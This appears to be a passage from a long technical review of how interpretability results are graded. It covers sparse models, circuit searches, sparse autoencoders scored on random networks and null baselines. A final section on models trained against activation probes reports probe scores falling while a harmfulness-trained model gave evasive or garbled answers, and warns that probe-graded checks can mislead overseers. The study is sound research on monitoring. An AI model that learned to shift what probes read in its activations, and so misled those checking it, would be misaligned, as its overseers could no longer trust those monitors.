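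One rater was less willing than the others to ignore weak activations and found an even larger gain, from about 20% to about 60%. That result doesn't answer the objection, because SoLU had already shrunk the weak activations before the rater saw them.

After publication, Elhage and colleagues added a caveat that the metric was "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments". They had hoped that a neuron with one clear meaning when it fires strongly would usually have one meaning in general. Later experiments made them doubt this, particularly when researchers optimise for neurons whose strong firings have a clear meaning.

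The SoLU models did provide some evidence independent of the rating. In a one-layer model, a neuron's output weights directly show which next tokens it makes more likely. One neuron fired on text in base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits, and its weights made the mixed-case fragments found in such text more likely. The weights might not have matched the interpretation, so the match supports it. But this evidence covers only one neuron and doesn't show how much of the network's computation the readable neurons account for.

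### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code while limiting the connections between neurons. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and tightened the limit over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other neurons.

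To grade the models, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. One was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another was to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task:

1. Treat each neuron, attention channel and connection point to the network's main data stream as a node, and give each node a switch.
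2. When a switch is off, freeze the node at its average activation over the training data.
3. Train the switches to keep the error on the task low while leaving as few nodes on as possible.
4. Adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a fixed target loss.
5. Count the edges, meaning the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

At any given target loss, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models (models with ordinary weights) that predicted code about equally well.

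### What the constraint guarantees

Setting weights to zero removes edges, so some of this reduction could occur without the computation becoming simpler. For example, if 50 neurons in a circuit each read from the same 50 channels, a dense model has 2,500 edges between them. If only one weight in 100 is nonzero, there are about 25 edges, but a reader still has to understand the same 100 nodes.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image classifiers. The circuits for recognising a class then had about 3 or 9 times fewer weights. Removing weights at random would shrink them about 3.3 or 10 times, so the circuits shrank no more than the network as a whole. But they contained a slightly larger share of the model's nodes, 15.6% to 15.9% compared with 15.0% before pruning.

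Zhang's networks were pruned after training, whereas OpenAI's were trained under a sparsity constraint. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), a partial replication that also used sparse training, is therefore a better guide to OpenAI's result. It measured circuit size by counting nodes. On two language tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one. On a third, only two of the sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller. Sparse training therefore seems to do more than remove edges, though the benefit varies by task.

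The 16-fold gap also depends on the dense baseline. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that the neurons of language models are as sparse a set of features as those found by sparse autoencoders. If so, a better search might find smaller circuits in dense models too, which would shrink the gap.

### Evidence beyond the edge count

Gao and colleagues had three other kinds of evidence. First, they disabled the nodes in each circuit and left the rest of the model intact, which severely impaired the model's performance on the task. The search had only looked for a set of nodes that could do the task without the rest of the model, so this separately tested whether the model needed them. This result does not show that the nodes work the same way in the full model as in the isolated circuit.

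In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) got weaker results from a similar test. They trained their own sparse model and found that disabling the chosen circuit did little harm or even helped on two of four tasks. However, their model kept about a third of its weights, they chose nodes by a different method, and they used the model as a baseline for a competing technique.

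Second, Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They had picked these circuits because they looked simple. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened a string, another records which kind it was, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

The circuit for brackets provides the best evidence. It detects open brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and outputs two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If this account is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as flat, while an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should have the opposite effect. Both predictions held, and lengthening the list also caused errors in the complete model and in dense models of similar ability. The predictions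 concerned behaviour on new inputs and could have failed however few edges the circuit had.

Third, they trained sparse models together with "bridges" that translate between their activations and those of a dense model. In one test, they changed a sparse model's representation of the quotation mark from double to single and passed the change through a bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test with a colon had a weaker effect. The bridges were trained to let each model work with the other's activations, so some transfer was to be expected, but that training did not target these edits. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

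### Circuits the model does not use

Drori found that the search can produce a circuit even for a nonsense task. The model had to continue a phrase with "is" if it contained a male name and "when" if it contained a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy. The circuit for choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 nodes. The search had apparently assembled the nonsense circuit from parts that the model used for other things.

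Another test used sentences about two people in which the correct pronoun refers to the first. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences where the two people were of opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed by detecting the second person's sex and choosing the pronoun for the other sex. The full model also handled sentences with two people of the same sex, giving the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit that met the target. These circuits were small and accurate on the original sentences, but many gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the sexes matched, so they did not do what the model does.

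Normalisation, which had hidden features from the SoLU raters, also helped keep the circuits small here. Removing nodes shrinks the total activation, and the model's final normalisation step scales up what remains, so a few nodes can produce a confident answer that the full model uses many nodes to produce. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger.

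Drori blames the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. OpenAI used the same search on sparse and dense models, so the flaw can explain the 16-fold gap only if it helps sparse models more. Zhang's results suggest the effect can differ between models. Without a limit on the rescaling, circuits from the dense image classifier matched their model's decisions much less well, while those from the 90% pruned one changed little. This made the pruned circuits look smaller by comparison. Drori also froze deleted nodes at zero instead of their average, which usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful.

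Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, replaces the activation of a supposedly irrelevant node with any value it takes on ordinary text. If the node really is irrelevant, the circuit should still work. They found this test much harder to satisfy than freezing nodes at their averages. They also call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. Their models were small, did simple tasks, and needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability.

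### What each grade could see

| | SoLU | Weight-sparse transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Large activations suppress small ones | Nearly all weights are zero |
| Main grade | Share of neurons whose strongest firings fit one idea | Number of edges in a task's circuit |
| Where information may have moved | Weak activations that LayerNorm enlarges | The exact sizes of activations |
| Can the grade detect this? | No | No |
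| A test that could | Examples at all activation strengths, after LayerNorm | Allowing each node only two values |

A model with few connections can carry more information through each one if its nodes use many activation levels. In OpenAI's circuit for brackets, one node takes different values outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. A reader then has to explain how strongly the node fires as well as when, but the number of connections stays the same.

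Gao and colleagues tested for this by restricting each node in a circuit to one of two values and measuring the error on the task. When they set more weights to zero while keeping the total number of parameters fixed, the circuits got smaller but generally performed worse under the two-value limit. The results were very noisy, so they are only weak evidence that information had moved, but they do show that two reasonable measures of readability can conflict on whether a sparser model is better.

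### Later tests of sparse models

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, October 2026) removes the small activations that LayerNorm could enlarge in SoLU models. Its small model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, keeps the 8 largest activations and sets the rest to exactly zero. A language model described 100 neurons from their strongest activations, then used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire on new examples. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

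Predicting new examples, including ones where the neuron doesn't fire, is a harder test than finding a pattern in strong firings. But the test still favoured strong activations, because it sampled positive examples in proportion to activation strength. It also covered only the constrained neurons, so it would not detect features that had moved into the attention layers.

One test of weight-sparse transformers, the kind of model OpenAI built, does not depend on circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set single weights to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They then had a language model write up to 100 short programs to predict those places, and kept the best one. A weight passed if restoring it only where the program predicted a change recovered at least 75% of the lost performance,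 and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

| Model | Pass on the same text | Pass on new text | Pass reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Choosing the best of 100 programs inflates the scores in the first column, just as choosing the best of 1,000 features did. The stricter tests on new text lower every score but widen the relative gap between sparse and dense models. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and training data. The share of weights that can be reliably explained is about six times as large in the sparse model as in the dense one.

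The test ignores weights that are zero, so a sparse model doesn't score higher just because more of its weights are zero. The constraint may still help indirectly, because when a model has few weights, each tends to matter more, and large effects are easier to measure and describe than tiny ones. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that about a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed reliably, while the dense models had hardly any weights that influential. The programs also predict only when a weight matters, without explaining what it does.

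Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that developers could train models to raise the share of weights that pass the test. The test would then help shape the model, so a high share would be much weaker evidence that the model is readable.

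## Sparse autoencoders and the scores they earn on random networks

Sparse training changes the network being interpreted, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves the network unchanged and re-expresses its activations. Researchers often grade SAEs on measures similar to those they used to build them. Several groups have tested these measures by randomizing either the network or parts of the SAE, and many of the scores barely fell.

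### The training loss

An SAE takes the activations x from one layer of a network and computes

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E),
x̂ = W_D h + b_D,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of h is the activation of one feature. The encoder W_E determines which inputs activate a feature, and the decoder W_D gives each feature a direction, which it adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

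‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |hᵢ|.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second pushes most features to zero. Some newer designs, such as TopK, drop the second term and keep only the k largest activations.

The loss does not measure whether features are meaningful. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, points out that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time and still explain nothing. Sparsity can also distort ordinary features. A feature for words that start with S may fail to activate on an arbitrary 5% of them, because more specific features already cover those words and leaving the general one inactive makes the representation sparser.

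### How a language model scores a feature

SAEs can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to inspect, so researchers use language models. In SAEBench, the procedure for each feature is as follows:

1. Collect passages that activate the feature, mainly the strongest ones, and mark the active words.
2. Ask a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to describe what the feature responds to.
3. Mix two of the most strongly activating passages, two more sampled in proportion to activation strength, and ten random ones.
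4. Give a language model the description and ask which of the 14 passages activate the feature. The score is its accuracy.

If the feature is inactive on the ten random passages, a judge that always answered "no" would score 71%. Other versions use equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so the same judge would score 50%. A score is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from the same test.

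The sparsity target links this grade to the training, because a feature that fires on fewer passages is usually easier to describe. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparser SAEs often did better on interpretability. Developers have also tended to choose between SAE designs by how well each reconstructs activations at a given sparsity, which is what SAEs are trained to do. The Matryoshka design was slightly worse than its rivals by that standard but much better at keeping separate concepts in separate features.

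Neurons in the Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues scored 86.6%, compared with 66.7% in a dense network of the same width, so width does not explain the gain. Testing an untrained network with the same limit of eight active neurons would show how much of the gain comes from the limit alone.

The choice of examples also links the description to its test, since strong activations supply most of the material for the description and are overrepresented in the test. A feature can therefore score well even if it means one thing when it fires strongly and several things when it fires weakly, as neurons in the SoLU models could.

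The same language model often writes the description and also makes the predictions used to score it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, mention a 2024 pipeline whose developers generated several descriptions of each neuron and fine-tuned a language model on the ones with the best scores. If that model's descriptions score well, it is partly because the model was trained on descriptions chosen for their scores.

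### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three random versions and a control. The versions differ partly in how they treat embeddings, the vectors a language model looks up for each token it reads. When the researchers re-randomised weights, they drew each matrix from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained one.

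The scoring test marked words in each passage, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged from the description whether the marks were right. These are the results for the largest Pythia model, with 100 features scored per SAE:

| Network | What is random | Automated score | Tokens that activate a typical feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Well above chance | More varied in later layers |
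| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | All weights except those that turn tokens into vectors and back | Overlaps with trained | One or a few |
| Fully re-randomised | All weights | Overlaps with trained | One or a few |
| Untrained | All weights, as they were before training | Overlaps with trained | One or a few |
| Noise control | The embeddings, drawn afresh each time a token occurs | Near chance | Many |

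The control shows that the score can fall when there is no structure to find. It did not fall for the random networks because each token always enters them as the same vector, which still produces a recognisable pattern after passing through random weights.

Suppose the input to a single layer is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of underlying features and D gives their directions. Multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same sparse z still produces the activations, so an SAE can still find it. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser. They do not claim to know which effect matters more in the language models.

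The last column of the table is based on how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens, measured by the entropy −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ, where pₜ is the share of the activation that falls on token t. The entropy is 0 for a feature that fires only on "small" and 3 for one that fires equally on eight tokens. In the random networks, features with higher entropy tended to have worse scores. The trained network also had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions, but the average score does not show this difference.

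Some descriptions also sound far more abstract than the features are. In one fully re-randomised network, a feature's three strongest examples were "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described the feature as nouns for individuals or entities that possess or have authority over something.

The result held when the researchers trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much data, and when they varied the number of features. On a Pythia model with a billion parameters, they also trained small SAEs with twice as many features as the layer has dimensions, instead of the usual 64 times, and with four features active at a time instead of 32. These small SAEs reconstructed the activations much less well but got similar automated scores.

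Trained and random networks do not always score alike. Heap and colleagues found a wider gap in the smallest models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers found that automated scores distinguished trained networks from random ones. Another group found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, does not correspond to a single token that a random network could pass along.

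### SAEBench's comparison

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with more measures. They trained SAEs on one layer of Pythia-1B before and after the model's own training.

| Measure | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Whether the model's predictions survive when the SAE's output replaces the activations | Trained clearly higher |
| Sparse probing | Whether a single feature can identify a concept, such as a text's language | Trained clearly higher |
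| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting gender features stops a classifier from using gender to guess professions | Trained clearly higher |
| Automated score | Whether a description predicts activations | Trained slightly higher |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting one class's features harms only that class's probe | Random higher |

The measures that use human labels therefore mostly separated the two networks, partly because the trained network itself contains more of the labelled information. A probe on its raw activations was 94% accurate, compared with 84% for the random network. On the random network, the SAE features did about as well as the raw activations, or worse.

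The automated score barely differed between the networks, although the judge's task differed from the one Heap and colleagues used, and such choices can shift the scores. The score still distinguishes SAEs from other ways of dividing up activations, since SAE features scored far above individual neurons and principal components on Google's Gemma models. It seems to measure whether activations have been split into describable pieces, which is possible in a random network too.

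The random network's SAEs scored higher on targeted probe perturbation. For each class, such as dentists or architects in a set of biographies, the researchers train a probe and delete the SAE features it relies on most. The score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop for the other classes' probes. Karvonen and colleagues explain that the score measures changes within one model, and that probes on the random network start from a much lower accuracy, so comparing the two networks may be misleading. They caution against taking the result as a sign that the measure is poor.

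This is a good reason to distrust the comparison, but it does not explain why the random network scored higher. A probe that starts at 84% accuracy can lose 34 points before it reaches chance, while one that starts at 94% can lose 44. A lower starting accuracy should therefore lower the score, unless weaker probes are also easier to disrupt. Another possible explanation is that features in a random network mostly respond to single words. Removing the feature for "teeth" would hurt only the probe for dentists, whereas a trained network may use a broader medical feature for several professions.

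### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and made parts of the SAE random instead. Their main tests used Gemma-2-2B. In one version, they fixed every feature's direction at its random starting value and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder, so the inputs that activate each feature were determined at random. A "soft-frozen" version let the directions change but kept their cosine similarity to their starting values at 0.8 or more.

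Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact in the model, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

| SAE | Variance explained | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

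(The two columns come from different SAE designs.)

On the automated score, the soft-frozen SAE reached 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but in these results only the soft-frozen version comes close, and it is not very random. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting position. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the SAE had 73,728 features. If the starting directions are uniformly random, the closest one to any given target has a cosine of only about 0.09 with that target. Turning it 37 degrees towards the target raises the cosine to about 0.67. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a great deal, so its good scores are weak evidence that random features do as well as learned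 ones.

The probing results are harder to dismiss. An SAE with completely fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one, and one with a random encoder scored 0.65. The test picks the feature most closely associated with each concept, and among tens of thousands of random features, some will respond more to French than to English. Testing on held-out text does not correct for this, because the association comes from chance in the weights rather than in the sample, so the feature will also respond more to new French text.

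The researchers also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave each SAE the right number of features and the right sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. This is stronger evidence against grading SAEs by reconstruction, because the researchers knew the true features. But the artificial features occurred independently, unlike features of real language.

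### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts a famous null baseline from brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels whose activity appeared to depend on the photographs.

The mistake was running thousands of tests without adjusting the threshold, so some passed by chance. This error differs from circular validation. A stricter threshold would have removed the salmon's active voxels, but it further inflates circular correlations.

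A null baseline can expose both errors because it runs the whole procedure on a system known to lack the property. Anything the procedure itself adds, whether through many tests, selection or a shared metric, also appears in the baseline. For example, the developer who picked the best of 1,000 equally good features overrated it by 0.16, and would overrate the best of 1,000 worthless features by the same amount if the noise were the same. The baseline has to include the selection step, because scoring one worthless feature chosen at random would miss the error.

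*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) turns this into a general proposal. It treats an explanation as a parameter that researchers estimate from limited data, like a slope in a regression. They should state which questions about the network the explanation must answer, which explanations they allow and how they measure error. Then they should test the best explanation against stated alternatives, such as a network with random weights. If they apply the same method to B random networks, the p-value is

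p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applies this test to probes on BERT, an older language model. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random weights.

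The choice of baseline determines what the test can show. In one experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. In copies that kept the trained embeddings but had random layers after them, this fell to about 38%, while the trained layers ended well above that. Because both versions had the same embeddings, the difference shows what the later layers contribute. Comparing the trained network with guessing would not have separated that contribution from the geographic information already in the embeddings.

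An explanation can score better on a trained network than on a random one and still be wrong. Suppose neurons A and B both copy an input X, and the output is on if either neuron is on. A circuit with only A and a circuit with only B each reproduce the output perfectly, so both would pass the random-network comparison. Researchers can rule out the B-only circuit by forcing A on when X is off. The network's output then turns on, but the B-only circuit predicts that it stays off.

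### Shared judges in information retrieval

Checking a judge for bias requires comparing its grades with grades from people. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for 60 search systems from a 2024 competition, using Umbrela, a tool that has a language model grade how relevant a document is to a query.

Umbrela and human assessors largely agreed on which of the original systems were better. They disagreed on about 8% of pairs of systems, which gives a Kendall's tau (the share of pairs on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree) of 0.84. The researchers then used Umbrela's grades to reorder each system's results and graded the systems again. Disagreement rose to 18% of pairs, and tau fell to 0.63. Among the top 20 systems, tau was only 0.44.

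Umbrela now scored twelve systems above 0.95 out of 1, while human assessors scored them between 0.68 and 0.72. But the reordering had also improved the systems' human scores. Umbrela was useful for shaping the systems, and its grades became misleading only when the researchers also used it to evaluate them.

This is close to a worst case, because Dietz and colleagues reordered the results using the same grades they later used for scoring. A developer who used the same judge on different queries would probably see less inflation. One system in the original competition already included a language-model grader, and it scored 0.81 on Umbrela's grades and 0.63 on human grades.

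An SAE developer who used the same language model to select and grade features would run the same risk. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one family of language models for evaluation, but they warn that different models may share biases because their training data overlap. Human checks can also fail if people see the model's answer first, because they tend to accept it even when it is wrong.

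### What a tie with a random network means

The comparison between a random network and a dead salmon is imperfect. The salmon had no response to the photographs, so every active voxel was a false positive. A random network responds differently to different tokens, and a feature that fires on "Stark" correctly describes part of that response. The automated score correctly indicates that such a feature is easy to predict, but it isn't evidence that the network learned the feature or that the feature does anything useful in the network's computation.

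A tie between trained and random networks therefore undermines the average score as evidence of learning, but it does not show that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks. Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that conclusion, and the gaps in SAEBench's other measures are evidence against it. Similarly, in brain research, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) warn in *Go Figure* against treating every voxel below the significance threshold as if it had no effect.

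Researchers also can't measure what a network learned by subtracting a random network's score from its score. Suppose 90% of a random network's features respond to single words and score 0.9, while the other 10% score 0.6, for an average of 0.87. In a trained network, half the features might respond to single words and score 0.9, while the other half respond to broader ideas and score 0.84. The average is again 0.87, so subtraction gives zero, even though half of the trained network's features are of a kind the random network lacks. Comparing only features that fire on many different tokens would reveal the difference, because those features score 0.84 in the trained network and 0.6 in the random one.

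## Language models trained against probes and checked with probes

Some researchers train language models to change what a probe reads in their activations, then use probes again to check the result.

Researchers can use three kinds of evidence to evaluate a model trained against probes. Behavioural evidence comes from a person or another program judging the model's answers without looking at its activations. Frozen-probe evidence comes from a probe that stayed fixed while the model trained. Refitted-probe evidence comes from a new probe trained on the changed model. Four experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide all three kinds of evidence, which do not always agree.

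### How the probes shaped the models

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Google's Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false statements. They work at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims in Gemma's long answers and checked them by searching the web. The researchers then trained four probes on Gemma's activations to imitate Gemini's verdicts, and used them as follows:

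1. One probe marks each factual claim as Gemma writes.
2. A second estimates the probability that the claim is false.
3. If that probability is high, Gemma receives a separate prompt about the claim and decides whether to keep, retract or correct it.
4. A third probe scores retractions, and a fourth scores corrections.
5. Reinforcement learning makes Gemma more likely to write retractions and corrections that score well.

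The probes in steps 1 and 2 form a monitor, and those in step 4 supply the reward. During training, the researchers fed the model's text to a frozen copy of the original Gemma and ran the reward probes on that copy instead of on the model being trained. They multiplied the probe's score by scores for clarity and for staying on topic, so a high probe score alone was not enough for a high reward.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Jan Wehner and Mario Fritz had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, reply to toxic online comments. A RoBERTa text classifier labelled each reply as toxic or not. Wehner and Fritz trained linear probes to predict these labels from Gemma's activations, then used the probes in two ways.

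For preference training, the original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. The probe picked the least toxic reply as the preferred one and the most toxic as the rejected one, and the model learned to make preferred replies more likely. The usual name for this technique is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For supervised training, the model learned to imitate the toxic comments themselves, with a penalty:

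loss = imitation loss + λ · p(toxic),

where p(toxic) is the probe's estimate from the model's current activations and λ was 1. Only this penalty acts on the activations. In preference training, the probe sorts the replies beforehand and has no further role.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares frozen probes with probes that change during training. The researchers used Mistral 7B, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B that had been stripped of its refusals. They fitted probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless texts from BeaverTails, a labelled collection. If z is a probe's score for a token, with positive values indicating harm, the loss was the average over tokens of

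max(0, 1 + z).

The first term reaches zero only when every token scores −1 or lower. A second term kept the model close to the original on ordinary requests. The researchers froze the probe in some runs, while in others they trained it further or replaced it with a newly fitted one after each step of the model's training. Some runs used 16 probes together, and a text counted as harmless only if none of them fired. The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty.

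Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, another Goodfire paper, wanted to stop models from picking up unintended habits, such as overusing bold text, from data about which answers people prefer. One of their methods changes the reward r for giving answer y to prompt x:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ s(x, y),

where s measures how strongly the answer expresses the unwanted concept. The score can come from a probe, an SAE feature or a steering vector, which is a direction that makes the model express the concept when researchers add it to the activations. Subtracting the score removes the incentive cleanly only if the concept is independent of the others in the reward. Other methods filtered the training data or applied the steering vector during training.

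| Target and model | What shaped the model | What graded its behaviour | Link between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements, Gemma-3-12B | Reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model | Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | Gemini labelled the probes' training data |
| Toxicity, Gemma-3-1B | One or ten frozen probes | RoBERTa classifier | The classifier labelled the probes' training data |
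| Harmful answers, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | Frozen, updated or retrained probes | StrongREJECT, a score for how much an answer helps with a harmful request | None apparent |
| Dishonesty, Qwen3-14B | Updated probes | MASK, a benchmark of lying under pressure | None apparent |
| Formatting, Llama-3.1-8B | Probes, SAE features or steering vectors | A search for the formatting marks in the text | None |

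### Choosing what to train against

Bhalla and colleagues also used interpretability before training, to predict which habits a model would learn from a dataset. Their main dataset, Dolci, contains about 260,000 pairs of answers, each with one chosen and one rejected. They sorted SAE features into 814 groups that tend to fire together, and the answer pairs into 512 topics. For each combination of feature group and topic, they checked whether the features were more strongly associated with the chosen answer within the topic than outside it.

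The researchers sorted the pairs by the sum of a feature group's activity in both answers, then tested the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. Two pairs about violent content therefore fall under the same topic even if the chosen answer is a refusal in one and the rejected answer is a refusal in the other. Sorting by the difference would have been circular, because the test would only have recovered the sorting.

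If a coin toss decided which answer in each pair counted as chosen, the sums would stay the same, so the topics would too, but the expected difference within every topic would be zero. The selection therefore meets the condition for independence that Kriegeskorte and colleagues set for brain imaging.

The number of tests is a bigger problem. There are more than 416,000 combinations of topic and feature group, and some will look strong by chance. Bhalla and colleagues split the pairs in half and kept a combination only if its effect had the same sign in both halves. About half the combinations with no real effect would pass this test. They then ranked the remaining combinations by the smaller of the two effects, which is stricter. But they used both halves to select the top combinations, so neither half gives an unbiased estimate of effect size.

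For a better test, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the dataset and compared its answers before and after. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variance in how much each feature group changed. A second version of the analysis, which looked for habits tied to particular kinds of prompt, accounted for 58%. These predictions could have failed, but the researchers used the same SAE to make them and to measure the outcome, on prompts from the same dataset. Both steps would have missed any habit for which the SAE had no feature.

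One prediction passed an outside check. The analysis indicated that Dolci rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the model did worse on publicly available safety benchmarks after training than before.

### What changed in the models' behaviour

Prasad and colleagues report that their system reduced false claims by 58%. For every 100 false claims the original model made, the trained model made 10 fewer without help from the probes. The researchers also inserted corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate and prevented another 35. The corrections themselves resolved a further 13.

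The system that achieved the 58% reduction still uses the probes. The monitor decides where to intervene, and the reward probes pick the best of 32 attempts. The original model, with the same monitor and inserted corrections but no training, achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. Training and the choice among 32 attempts account for the rest.

Gemini, not a probe, counted the false claims used to calculate the 58% reduction, but Gemini also labelled the probes' training data. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of vague correction, the probes will have learned to reward it and the final count will include it as a success. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the same tools makes most labels consistent by construction, and say they audited the labels by hand. Checking a sample of final answers with a different fact-checker would show how much of the reduction depends on Gemini.

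They also tested whether the model had simply become more cautious. It made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, though the number fell to 59.1 when they inserted corrections. Scores on ten standard benchmarks hardly changed. The largest drop was on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 69.2 to 67.2.

In the toxicity experiment, preference training reduced the share of toxic replies from 23% to 14% with one probe and 15% with ten. When the RoBERTa classifier chose the preferred replies instead, the share fell to 11%. The same classifier also identified the toxic replies in the test, so the comparison favours it. With only 100 test prompts, the difference between one probe and ten is a single reply, and each method had only one training run. Supervised training on toxic comments raised the share to 38% without the probe penalty and to 35% with it, a difference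 of three replies.

The behavioural evidence in the harmfulness experiment is more independent. Continuously updated probes greatly reduced the StrongREJECT score, and the researchers confirmed this on 40 other harmful requests that they had not used to choose the final models. The probes' labels came from BeaverTails, not from StrongREJECT, so the labels and the score have no obvious errors in common.

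The final models scored low on harmful answers, but explicit refusals made up at most 1% of their responses. When asked how to make a bomb, the trained Llama gave a recipe for chicken fajitas and called it a "bomb dish". Many other responses, especially from Mistral, were garbled text. The models kept at least 95% of their performance on general benchmarks, but those benchmarks contain ordinary questions and would not reveal garbled responses to harmful ones.

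Qwen's honesty on MASK rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single probe per layer and to 0.75 with several, and its answers remained coherent. The researchers seem to have picked the most honest version of the model from the training run and reported its score on the same 100 prompts used to pick it, which would inflate the score. If 30 versions were equally honest and their errors were independent, the top scorer's result would be about 0.09 too high. The true excess is probably smaller because every version answered the same prompts. Selection therefore can't explain the gain of 0.28, though it could account for a fair part of the gain of 0.16.

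The formatting experiment had the most objective grade. Bhalla and colleagues checked whether a model still overused bold text, tables or emoji by searching its answers for the characters that produce them. Filtering the data and subtracting a concept score from the reward both worked well. The search also showed that training against a probe for one kind of formatting often reduced the other kinds. The probe had apparently learned to detect formatting in general. A developer who graded the model with that probe would have seen the score fall and concluded that the training had removed only the intended habit.

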